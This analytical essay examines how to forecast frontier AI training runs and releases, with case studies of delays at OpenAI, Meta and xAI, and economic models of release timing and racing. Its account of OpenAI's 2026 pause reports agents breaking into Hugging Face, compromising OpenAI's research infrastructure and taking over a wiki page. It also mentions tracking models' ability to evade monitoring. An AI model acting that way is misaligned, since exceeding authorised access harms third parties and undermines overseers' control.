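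A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity because it would give no probability to text containing a Z. Auditors would catch that trick easily but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues are more worried that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, then improve very quickly once it was lifted or broken. They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

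Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning (RL), companies can manipulate it, and a limit on loss would push them to rely more on RL. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the first drawback. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of an index of general ability that Epoch AI created.

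| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The concern about RL is partly about safety. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal adds that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks in late November.

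If developers adopted a common limit, forecasters would have a gate with a published test. They could also estimate when a developer would reach it, because researchers can predict the loss of a large run fairly well from the losses of small ones. Predicting loss years ahead is harder. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in a straight line would have put the limit many years away.

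The length of the wait would be even harder to forecast. Alder needs two months to repair a fault, but nobody knows how long it would take to invent a better way of monitoring AI. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubted that researchers would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to resume. A developer at the limit might therefore train a smaller base model and add more RL, as Kaplan feared, to keep its release date even though it would miss its size target.

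### Where the two kinds of model disagree

Fixed-endpoint and staged-decision models lead to different expectations about the record of past targets.

| What outsiders can observe | Fixed-endpoint model | Staged-decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Early and late in similar numbers, if the inputs are unbiased | Mostly late, with a few very long delays |
| Changes of size | Only when chips or the start date change | Also after good or bad results, sometimes with a change of name |
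| Cancellations | None | Some, mostly before the developer has spent most of the money |
| Timing of revisions | When estimates of hardware, budgets or algorithms change | Soon after test results, a rival's release or other news |

In a staged-decision model, timing errors skew late because failing a gate adds months, while passing one easily saves little time. But a late skew in actual runs is weak evidence for the model, because the planning fallacy would produce the same pattern without any gates, and anyone can add an average delay to a fixed-endpoint forecast.

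Changes in a model's size are more informative, as long as the reason is known. A developer with a fixed deadline also trains a smaller model if its chips arrive late. Only a staged-decision model predicts that a developer whose chips all arrived on time will shrink the model, or release a different one under its name, because the results were poor. The release date alone doesn't reveal a decision to substitute a different model.

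The timing of revisions is probably the best way to distinguish developers that decide in stages from those that were too optimistic. An overly optimistic developer has little reason to change its date until the deadline is close. One that decides in stages should change its date after a review, which may come months before the deadline, and should sometimes move it earlier when the results are good. Outsiders can only partly check this prediction, because they can find the exact day of a rival's release but rarely learn when an internal test took place.

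### Could the staged-decision model be wrong?

A model that allows delays, early releases, smaller models and cancellations can be tested if it gives their probabilities in advance. Without numbers, it can explain any outcome after the event. If Alder is on time, it passed its gates; if it is late, it must have failed one. In the version with unrelated failures, a project has a 10% chance of slipping by six months or more, so the probability that four out of ten projects slip that far is about 1%. If that happened, the forecaster should drop that version. The mixture of sound and troubled projects gives the same result a probability of about 8%, so the evidence would favour the mixture by a factor of seven.

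The objection is stronger against the gates themselves. Two gates that Alder passes 64% of the time, with each failure adding 1.8 months, give the same 41% chance of being on time and the same mean slip of two months as the original four. It is hard to distinguish the two versions from release dates. A forecaster who knows nothing about a developer's actual reviews could choose either, and would do just as well to apply a past rate of lateness directly.

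In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal warned that a series of decisions isn't a real option merely because the company could stop at each one. As Tewari summarises their conditions, the company needs a credible right to go ahead later, a limit on what it can lose, and a real decision to make when the time comes. Adner and Levinthal were especially doubtful about projects in which the company's own work affects the result and managers are free to change the goal. Such managers can always argue that more work, or another use for the product, will rescue the project, so it never clearly fails.

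Frontier models fit that description well. After a bad trial, Alder's engineers might say that a $0.2 billion repair would turn the poor model into the good one. Success is worth $1.5 billion, so the repair is worth trying if it has more than a 13% chance of working. The people who estimate that chance usually want to continue, and they can make the same case after each failure. Alder would keep paying for repairs long after the original $0.1 billion trial. Options theory would predict that Alder cancels the model, but outsiders would see a model that was always a few months away.

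Settling the details before the first gate solves both problems. A forecast based on Alder's promise of a public release on 1 December 2027 could read as follows (the figures are invented).

| What to fix in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| The event | Anyone can use the model through a website or paid API |
| Which model counts | Any new Alder model with at least half the announced training compute, whatever its name |
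| The gates and their dates | Small trials by March 2027, base-model tests by September, safety tests by November |
| What counts as passing | For the base model, a loss within 1% of the prediction from small runs |
| What happens after a failure | 70% a two-month delay, 20% a smaller model on time, 10% cancellation |
| How failures are related | Half of projects pass each gate 95% of the time, half 65% |
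| When the count ends | A model not released by 1 December 2029 counts as cancelled |
| What would refute the forecast | Four or more of ten comparable models slipping six months or more because of unrelated failures |

The probability of cancellation needs the most care. If Alder has never stopped a run after a bad review, the forecaster should set that probability close to zero and allow for longer delays. A published stopping rule that an outside auditor can check would justify a higher probability.

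## Training runs paused, resized or dropped part-way

Forecasters have only a handful of public cases for estimating the probability of a delay or cancellation, most of them at OpenAI, Meta and xAI. In the two best-known early cases, the developer changed its plans because a very large model turned out worse than hoped.

### Orion and GPT-5

Orion was OpenAI's internal name for a successor to GPT-4. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had initially intended it as GPT-5. In December 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported on the project's problems in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), which PYMNTS summarises in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. OpenAI had been working on Orion for more than 18 months and had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months, but the results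 fell short of what its researchers had hoped for. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had expected the model by the middle of 2024. TechSpot adds that the first run went more slowly than planned, which suggested that a full-scale run would take an extremely long time.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about eight months later than Microsoft had expected. The model was so expensive to run that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the company hadn't decided whether to keep offering the model to outside programmers, and OpenAI withdrew that access in July.

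OpenAI gave the name GPT-5 to a different design, which Altman announced in February 2025 would combine the company's main series of models with its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. He also cancelled the separate release of the reasoning model o3, which OpenAI had planned for February or March, according to TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims*. He reversed the decision in April, partly because combining everything had proved harder than he expected. OpenAI released o3 that month and GPT-5 in August.

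GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to take less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new reinforcement learning methods. Improving a model through post-training now took less compute than improving it through more pretraining, and OpenAI could apply the new methods sooner to a small model than to one the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because post-training would soon need far more compute. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, Altman said that OpenAI had fallen behind "specifically on pretraining in research", so OpenAI may have chosen the smaller run partly because it hadn't solved a problem with pretraining.

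### Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training the model. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active. Meta said Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Meta had also used Behemoth to help train a smaller model, Maverick, which it released immediately.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had planned to release Behemoth in April, then in June, and had now postponed it until the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. Meta had meanwhile set up a new research group whose leaders discussed abandoning Behemoth, and the company never released the model.

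Meta had enough chips to train Behemoth, and the trouble came when it saw the results, so a forecast based on the model's size would have missed it. Meta had prepared about 30 trillion tokens for the Llama 4 models, and reported that 32,000 GPUs were each doing 390 trillion useful operations a second on Behemoth. If the model trained on all of those tokens, pretraining needed 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 48 days at that speed.

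Meta had paid for nearly all of Behemoth's training by July, which also fits badly with the theory that developers cancel runs early, before they have spent most of the money. But releasing Behemoth would have meant paying to run a very large model for every user, and risking embarrassment if it did worse than advertised. Meta had also already got some of Behemoth's value through Maverick. Finishing a poor model makes sense only if the model is worth more than all the remaining costs, including those after training.

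### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service that it used for training, according to its report *Research acceleration* (published 6 September 2026). A container is a closed-off software environment in which a model can run code, and teaching a model to program through reinforcement learning requires huge numbers of them. OpenAI later restored the service with many new restrictions, but the compute going into reinforcement learning fell sharply while its teams adapted their work.

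OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. Other research and product work continued. The pause also affected OpenAI's next model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of its RL compute for Astra-class models on runs to test the new safety and security measures.

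The second interruption was triggered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a 2023 safety policy that sets a "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. A model can reach this level, for example, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, after several days of tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra. The next day it paused all Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

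Over the following week, the number of GPUs working on RL for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These three percentages are enough to work out how OpenAI had divided its RL compute beforehand. If Astra-class models had a share *a*, then

0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*

and *a* is about 0.255, or a quarter.

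| GPUs used for RL (total before 7 August = 100) | Before | In the week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

If progress depended only on compute, RL on Astra would have lost about four days of work that week, and OpenAI's RL as a whole about four hours. The real loss to research was probably greater, because OpenAI's teams had presumably been using their chips in the way they thought best and had to switch to their second choice. The figures also cover only one week, and the events of July had already affected the baseline level of Astra work.

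July was different because the shutdown affected every team that needed containers, so there were fewer places to move the work. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security measures came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Restricting one model delays that model and may bring others forward, but a fault in a shared system delays several at once, so anyone who has forecast dates for three OpenAI models is likely to be wrong about all three.

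The longest interruption was to OpenAI's largest planned RL run, which was for later versions of Astra and was still on hold on 18 August. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported Altman saying that the company expected to launch new models soon but that the pause would affect later releases. 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, reported that executives gave no estimate of how long the delay would last and that Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, said things were still far from back to normal. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. If the hold began with the shutdown on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

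Astra came out soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level but judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later, 27 days after the August restrictions began. Outsiders cannot calculate how long the release was delayed because OpenAI had not announced a release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called the original timing unclear, although a White House official confirmed that OpenAI planned to delay the release.

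Some of the new measures will also slow later runs. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring systems need about 20% as much compute as the model activity they monitor. In RL, much of the compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, so a run that used to take 60 days could take up to 72 on the same chips. OpenAI also expects its staff to pause any activity that sets off the most serious kind of alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike a failure at a planned review, such a pause can happen at any time, so longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. If pauses average *h* a month, a run of *T* months has a probability of e^(−*hT*) of avoiding them. With an average of one pause every 20 months, the chance of at least one interruption is 14% for a three-month run and 36% for a nine-month run.

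Forecasters can't assume that another company would have stopped in the same circumstances. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. A published stopping rule is useful to a forecaster only while the developer keeps it. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran its control measures, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

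### Delays at xAI and a delay caused by good news

Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for 12 September 2026. That day, he said it needed a few more days, possibly because xAI had set the length penalty in RL too high. 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) describes the symptoms as giving up too early on hard tasks and not checking work carefully.

A length penalty lowers the reward for long answers, so that the model doesn't waste time and compute. In its simplest form,

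average reward = chance of success − penalty × length

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of solving a hard problem if it writes 40,000 tokens of reasoning. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, the average reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, while the reward for giving up immediately is roughly zero, so the model learns to give up. With half that penalty, the average reward for trying is 0.1, so the model learns to persist. This problem is easy to miss because the model just gives shorter answers to easy questions.

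xAI, by then using the name SpaceXAI, released the model nine days late. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) advertises more careful checking of its own work and a longer RL run than for Grok 4.6. Nine days is long enough to continue RL with a lighter penalty, but probably too short to repeat a long run from the beginning, so xAI most likely repaired the model it had.

The delay to Grok 4.8 was longer. On 14 September, Musk said that the 2.5-trillion-parameter model would finish training that week and begin RL. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* reports that he announced the start of RL on 10 November, about seven weeks after the end of that week. He said development had taken longer partly because xAI had replaced JAX, a toolkit for writing training programs, and SGLang, which runs trained models, with its own systems in C and C++.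 xAI had also extensively changed the data used to train the model between pretraining and RL.

Musk already knew about the new software when he gave the earlier date in September, so he seems to have underestimated the remaining work. This is the planning fallacy rather than a response to a bad result. The changes to the examples might have been such a response, but Musk did not say what prompted them.

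Good results can also delay a model. In June 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's planned open-weight model because, he said, the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. *OpenAI's open model is delayed* reports that the release moved from June to later in the summer. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests, and The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him saying he was unsure how long they would take. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, so the indefinite delay lasted less than four weeks. A staged-decision model in which good results always bring the date forward would have got the June decision wrong, because OpenAI took extra time to improve the model with its discovery.

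### The cases outsiders never hear about

Outsiders know about the poor results of Orion and Behemoth because employees talked to reporters, whereas OpenAI announced its safety pause itself. Companies have an obvious reason to disclose safety pauses more readily than failed runs, since a pause makes them look responsible rather than incompetent. A count of the causes of known delays will therefore probably overestimate the share due to safety. Musk's account of the length penalty is a rare public admission of a training mistake.

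A company could also call a failed run a safety pause. 刘 quotes internet users who suspected that other laboratories would start doing so, and points out that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. This is unlikely in Astra's case, because OpenAI published data on its chips and released a much more capable model within a month. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how the larger RL run would have gone without the hold.

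Developers probably leave many changes unannounced. SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, guessed in August that other laboratories were slowing down without announcing it. OpenAI's own disclosures have had gaps. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mentions that the company's agents took over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had not made public. Outsiders cannot count a cancelled model if the developer never announced it.

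The opposite bias is that runs which go to plan are not news. Suppose developers change course in a fraction *q* of their runs, and the public hears how things went in a fraction *u* of those runs and a fraction *v* of the others. The share of known runs that changed course is then

*qu* / (*qu* + (1 − *q*)*v*)

If developers change course in 30% of runs, and the public hears about 60% of these but only 10% of the other runs, then 72% of the known runs will have changed course. A forecaster would need both disclosure rates to recover the true 30%, and nobody outside the companies knows them. If the two rates were equal, the known share would be correct on average, even in a small sample.

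The lack of very large models is weak evidence that runs were cancelled, because many of the missing runs may never have started. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* looked for models trained with 10^27 FLOP and found only a doubtful claim about xAI. One explanation was that most companies did not yet have a single data centre large enough and would have had to split the run between sites, which is less efficient.

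The best remedy is to choose the models before knowing what happens to them, for example by following every model that developers say they are training on a given day. Musk's statement in April 2026 that xAI was training seven models would be a good starting point if he had named them all. He has since explained the delays to Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8, but it isn't clear that either was among the seven.

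### What a random delay can explain

A forecaster could ignore developers' decisions and add a random delay, drawn from past slips, to a fixed-endpoint model. This would explain several of the cases well enough.

| Case | What a random delay explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | The late release | Nothing that affects the forecast |
| Grok 4.8 | The late start of RL | Nothing that affects the forecast |
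| OpenAI's open model | Both postponements | The choice of a better model over an earlier one |
| o3 | A release shortly after the planned months | The cancellation and its reversal |
| Astra | A later release | The chips that moved to other models |
| Orion and GPT-5 | The late releases | The change of name, and a smaller run while OpenAI's spending on compute was rising |
| Behemoth | The postponements | Meta's decision not to release it |

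The xAI cases give no reason to prefer a staged-decision model. Even if the length penalty was a failed gate, knowing that would not have helped outsiders predict the nine-day delay. The dates for o3 look equally ordinary, although OpenAI cancelled plans to release o3 separately between those dates.

A forecasting model in which every release eventually happens can't account for Behemoth, but a forecaster can fix that by adding a small probability of cancellation. GPT-5 is harder to account for. A forecaster in early 2024 could have correctly predicted that it would be late, without knowing anything about Orion's test results, and still have wrongly assumed that it would need more training compute than any earlier OpenAI model. Predicting a longer delay would not have corrected that mistake.

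## From a finished model to a public release

Even when a training run goes to plan, the model's release date remains uncertain. Once pretraining ends, the developer has to decide how much reinforcement learning (RL) to add, test the result, and find enough chips to run the model for customers. It may also change its plans in response to a rival's recent release.

### What remains after pretraining

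RL has no natural end point. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the figures behind the charts that Anthropic published in December. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, which differs from OpenAI's. But their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5, so most of the improvement probably came from later training. Anthropic released all three models, though it could have kept working and released only the last.

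Tests can also take longer than planned, because a bad result leads to new safeguards and then more tests, as happened with OpenAI's Astra.

Running a large model for customers takes many chips. Each token requires about two floating-point operations per active parameter, or 4 × 10^12 for a model with 2 trillion active parameters. An H100 at 20% utilisation would process about 50 tokens a second. If customers used a trillion tokens a day, the developer would need about 234,000 H100s, and more at busy times. A developer without enough chips can wait for more, charge a high price to limit demand, or use the large model to train a smaller one and sell that instead.

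### How long developers have waited

Developers rarely disclose the day on which training ended, so most of the known gaps have to start from some other public event.

| Model | Counting from | Counting to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4.5 | End of initial training, September 2024, according to press reports | Release, 27 February 2025 | 5 to 6 months |
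| o3 | OpenAI's publication of test results, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Grok 3 | Musk's statement that pretraining was complete, early January 2025 | Release, 17 February 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Report that training was complete, July 2025 | Never released | None |
| Grok 4.5 | Report that pretraining was complete, 9 June 2026 | Still in private testing, 28 June 2026 | At least 19 days |

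The six cases are too few and too different to show a trend. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that it had spent eight months before the launch on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvements, which accounts for roughly the whole gap between finishing the model and releasing it. No other company had a comparable model on sale then, so OpenAI had little to lose by waiting. But it took almost as long to release GPT-4.5 two years later, when it had several close competitors.

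The range matters when counting backwards from a release date. The earlier example allowed two months between the end of Alder's training and its release on 1 December 2027. With a gap like Grok 3's, training could end in mid-October, but with one like GPT-4's, it would have to end by about the start of May.

### What a developer loses by waiting

A finished model loses value even if nobody has used it, because rivals keep improving. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this with weekly sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most companies' models. A leading model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks, counted from its fourth week on sale, and falls by 96% in a year. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of the lost share. Zhang and colleagues found that they could predict the rate of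 loss fairly well from

rate of loss = *θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*

where *θ* is how strongly buyers respond to differences in ability, *s* is the model's market share and *g* is the yearly progress of the best models. Their estimates give 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 a year. On that basis, a model that a developer holds back for six weeks without improving it will enter the market with e^(−2.78 × 6/52), or 73%, of the share it could have had. Further RL during those weeks increases the model's share only if it improves the model faster than rivals are improving theirs.

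These figures apply to buyers who can switch models by changing one line of code. Large companies that have built a model into their systems probably switch more slowly. The data also can't isolate the effect of any one release. An incumbent's share fell about as much in the rare months without a comparable rival release as in the months after one, probably because earlier releases were still drawing customers away.

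Zhang and colleagues also derive a rule for when to release if rivals stand still. Let Δ be the improvement over the version already on sale, *G*(Δ) the extra yearly profit from releasing it, *G*′(Δ) the rate at which that profit rises with further improvement, *F* the cost of a release and *r* the interest rate. If *g* is now the developer's own rate of progress, it should release when

*g* × *G*′(Δ) / *r* = *G*(Δ) − *r* × *F*

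The left side is the lasting gain from waiting a little longer. The right side is the profit lost in the meantime, less the interest saved by paying for the release later. With their estimates of demand and progress, a 10% interest rate and a starting share of 27%, the rule gives about 20 months between releases. According to Zhang and colleagues, leading developers actually release a new version four to six times a year, and most of the difference is probably due to rivals.

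### Plans that hold only if no rival moves first

Suppose Alder has a competitor, Birch, with an equally good model. The first to release earns $2 billion if it releases now and $1 billion more for each month it waits, up to $8 billion after six months. The second earns $4 billion. Without Birch, Alder would wait the full six months. But if Alder expects Birch to release in month six, it earns more by releasing just before, and Birch can reason the same way. The expected date gets earlier until it reaches month two, when releasing first and releasing second both earn $4 billion.

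Economists call this a preemption game, a type that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed in 1985. If Alder announces a date six months away, it may sincerely intend to meet that date, but only as long as Birch stays quiet. The date also depends on what Alder believes about Birch. If Alder knows that Birch can't be ready before month five, it can safely wait almost until then.

In January 2025, Altman responded to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model by writing that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1, but Altman had already promised that model for around that time, so it isn't clear that OpenAI moved any release date.

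A rival's release can also delay a model. If Birch's new model is better than the one Alder has ready, Alder may prefer to keep training. In November 2026, Musk estimated that Grok 5 needed two or three months to surpass Claude Opus 5.5. His estimate fits this pattern because the wait depended on what Anthropic was selling.

### How the cost of a release affects the spacing

Zhang and colleagues simulated the rivalry as a game between two identical developers. The best ability that research can achieve rises steadily, and each month each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a model at that level or keeps selling its current one. The cost covers evaluation, safety work and setting up the service, and they express it as a percentage of the whole market's yearly revenue. They looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither developer would gain by changing its own.

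| Cost of a release | Releases per developer per year | Months from a rival's release to one's own | Changes of leader per year | Releases per developer per year if the two maximised joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 1% to 3% | No stable pattern | – | – | 1.5 to 2 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

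The two developers never release in the same month. A developer that pulls ahead by 0.3 on the paper's scale of ability raises its market share from 27% to 46%, while one that falls behind by 0.3 drops to 14%. Because a lead adds more market share than an equal lag removes, the two take turns pulling ahead.

The results at low cost match how often leading developers release models. But at costs between 1% and 3%, the game makes no prediction, because each developer's best strategy keeps changing in response to the other's. Zhang and colleagues think real costs run from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent, which overlaps with that range. The game also assumes that a developer can always release a model at the research frontier, but a real developer may not have finished training one.

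In the market data, releases come closer together than in the game. Anthropic had the largest share of revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, and its median frontier release came one week after a rival's. Nobody can train a frontier model in a week, so if Anthropic was responding to rivals, it must have had models almost ready.

Anthropic may not have been responding to its rivals' releases. Rivals released 22 frontier models over the period, roughly one every five weeks. If Anthropic had chosen its dates without regard to them, the median gap would have been between three and four weeks. The observed median of one week is noticeably shorter, but Anthropic made only eight frontier releases, so the difference could be due to chance.

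Even so, a forecaster should allow for the chance that a rival's release leads a developer to change its plan. If rivals release models at a rate of 22 in 116 weeks, a developer with a three-month plan can expect about 2.5 rival releases before its date. If these arrive at random and one in five leads the developer to change the date, the probability that none does is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and a developer close to its rivals in ability probably changes its plans more often.

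### Finished models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a finished model for its own staff. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, which 机器之心 compares with the company's public models.

| Month in 2026 | Best new public Claude model (score) | Internal model (score) | Internal model's lead | Internal model's pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 (174.6) | 175.8 | 1.2 | 0.238 |
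| September | Opus 5.5 (177.4) | 181.8 | 4.4 | 0.231 |
| November | Fable 5.2 (179.4) | 186.3 | 6.9 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's best public score rose 9.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 (June) and Fable 5.2 (November). At that rate, the November lead is three to four months of progress. Fable 5.2 has a pretraining loss of 0.237, almost the same as the August internal model, so Anthropic had a base model of about that quality roughly ten to fourteen weeks before the public did. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, with a loss of 0.732 compared with 0.761 for its best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also covered an unreleased model.

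Some of these models may be waiting for tests to finish, and Anthropic may never release others because it has already made something better. But Anthropic still uses them internally. The internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest one its staff use, and a model that speeds up research is valuable even without customers. The release game leaves out this value because the developers in it earn money only from models on sale, so it probably exaggerates the pressure to release.

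Unreleased models also weaken the link between training dates and release dates. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a six-week delay that moved the company's next pretraining run to January. Amodei said Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and called the delay "very substantial" given that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic could release its November model during the delay, so customers might not notice a gap. The delay is more likely to affect releases later in 2027.

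机器之心 reports that Amodei has also proposed an internal waiting period. After finishing a new frontier model, a developer would evaluate it for some days before using it to research more capable AI. This would add another date between the end of training and the public release, and outsiders would probably not see that date.

### When rivals stop, and whether they can tell

Competing developers might also stop training altogether if they thought the next model too dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which advances its technology until it decides to stop permanently. Progress raises a firm's profit but also risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is.

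A firm that expects its rival to stop immediately should continue while

percentage gain in profit from further progress > added risk of disaster

A firm should continue if the next month of progress would raise profit by 3% and add a 2% risk of disaster, but stop if the added risk is 4%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when two firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past the point where the percentage gain in profit equals the added risk, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. At least one of them will go at least as far as a firm without a competitor would.

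Slow monitoring can remove this limit. If Birch takes a long time to learn that Alder has stopped, it keeps going, and Alder has given up profit without making itself much safer. Both may then continue until the disaster happens. With faster monitoring, both eventually stop, but each would rather the other stop first, so they can overshoot. Under certain conditions, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay in detection.

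Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival would never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms keep racing no matter how good the monitoring is. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

A competitor sees a public release immediately but may not learn about an internal model for months. Publishing loss curves lets competitors find out sooner, which is one reason to do it, although Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. But the theory assumes that stopping is permanent, and a six-week delay gives a rival much less reason to stop too. Keeping a model from the public wouldn't help either, because the risk in the theory comes from developing the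 technology rather than selling it.

### Which dates are forecasts of training

Outsiders can check an announced date for the end of pretraining against the developer's chips and the size of the run, because the date is mainly a forecast of training. A release date for a model that has not begun pretraining also depends on the developer's later decision about whether and when to release it. The training calculation gives the earliest possible release date. The forecaster should add between six weeks and seven months to it and allow for some chance that the model is never released.

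Once training is over, the release date is mostly a commercial choice, subject to safety tests. If a developer promises to release a model when it overtakes a competitor, the date also depends on the competitor's progress. The announcement alone may not show whether the date still depends on training. Musk promised Grok 4.7 for a particular day while its RL settings still needed correcting, so even a date a few days away can depend on training. If Alder finished both pretraining and RL in June, news about its chips should hardly change a forecast of a December release unless Alder lacks the capacity to serve customers. News that Birch has a model in private testing should change it more.

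## Model-size, compute and release-date targets against what happened

Developers often promise that a named language model will start training, finish a training stage or be released by a certain time. Between May 2023 and September 2026, they made at least 27 such promises that outsiders can date and check, and they kept 12. Targets for computing power and spending fared worse, although they are harder to check.

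### Which promises count

Journalists write about missed dates more readily than about kept ones, so the result depends on which promises are counted. The table includes a promise only if the developer or one of its executives made it in public and named a date, a period, or a number of weeks or months. It excludes promises of "soon" and plans that reporters learned from unnamed insiders. In February 2025, for example, Reuters reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had planned to release its R2 model in early May. DeepSeek did not release R2 that year, but it had never publicly promised to do so by early May.

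The table lists each model's first announced date and at most one revised date, so that repeated promises don't fill it. Invitations to a launch a day or two away don't count, and a timetable of several versions counts once, by its last date. A model promised for a given period is due on the last day of that period, so "August" means 31 August, "early 2025" the end of March, "mid-June" 20 June and "summer" 22 September. "A couple" means two and "a few" means three. Using the last day is generous to developers, because using the middle of each period would turn two or three of the kept promises into missed ones.

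A model still unreleased on 7 December 2026 counts as late. Where the day of the promise is uncertain, the table gives the slip with an approximate ratio or none.

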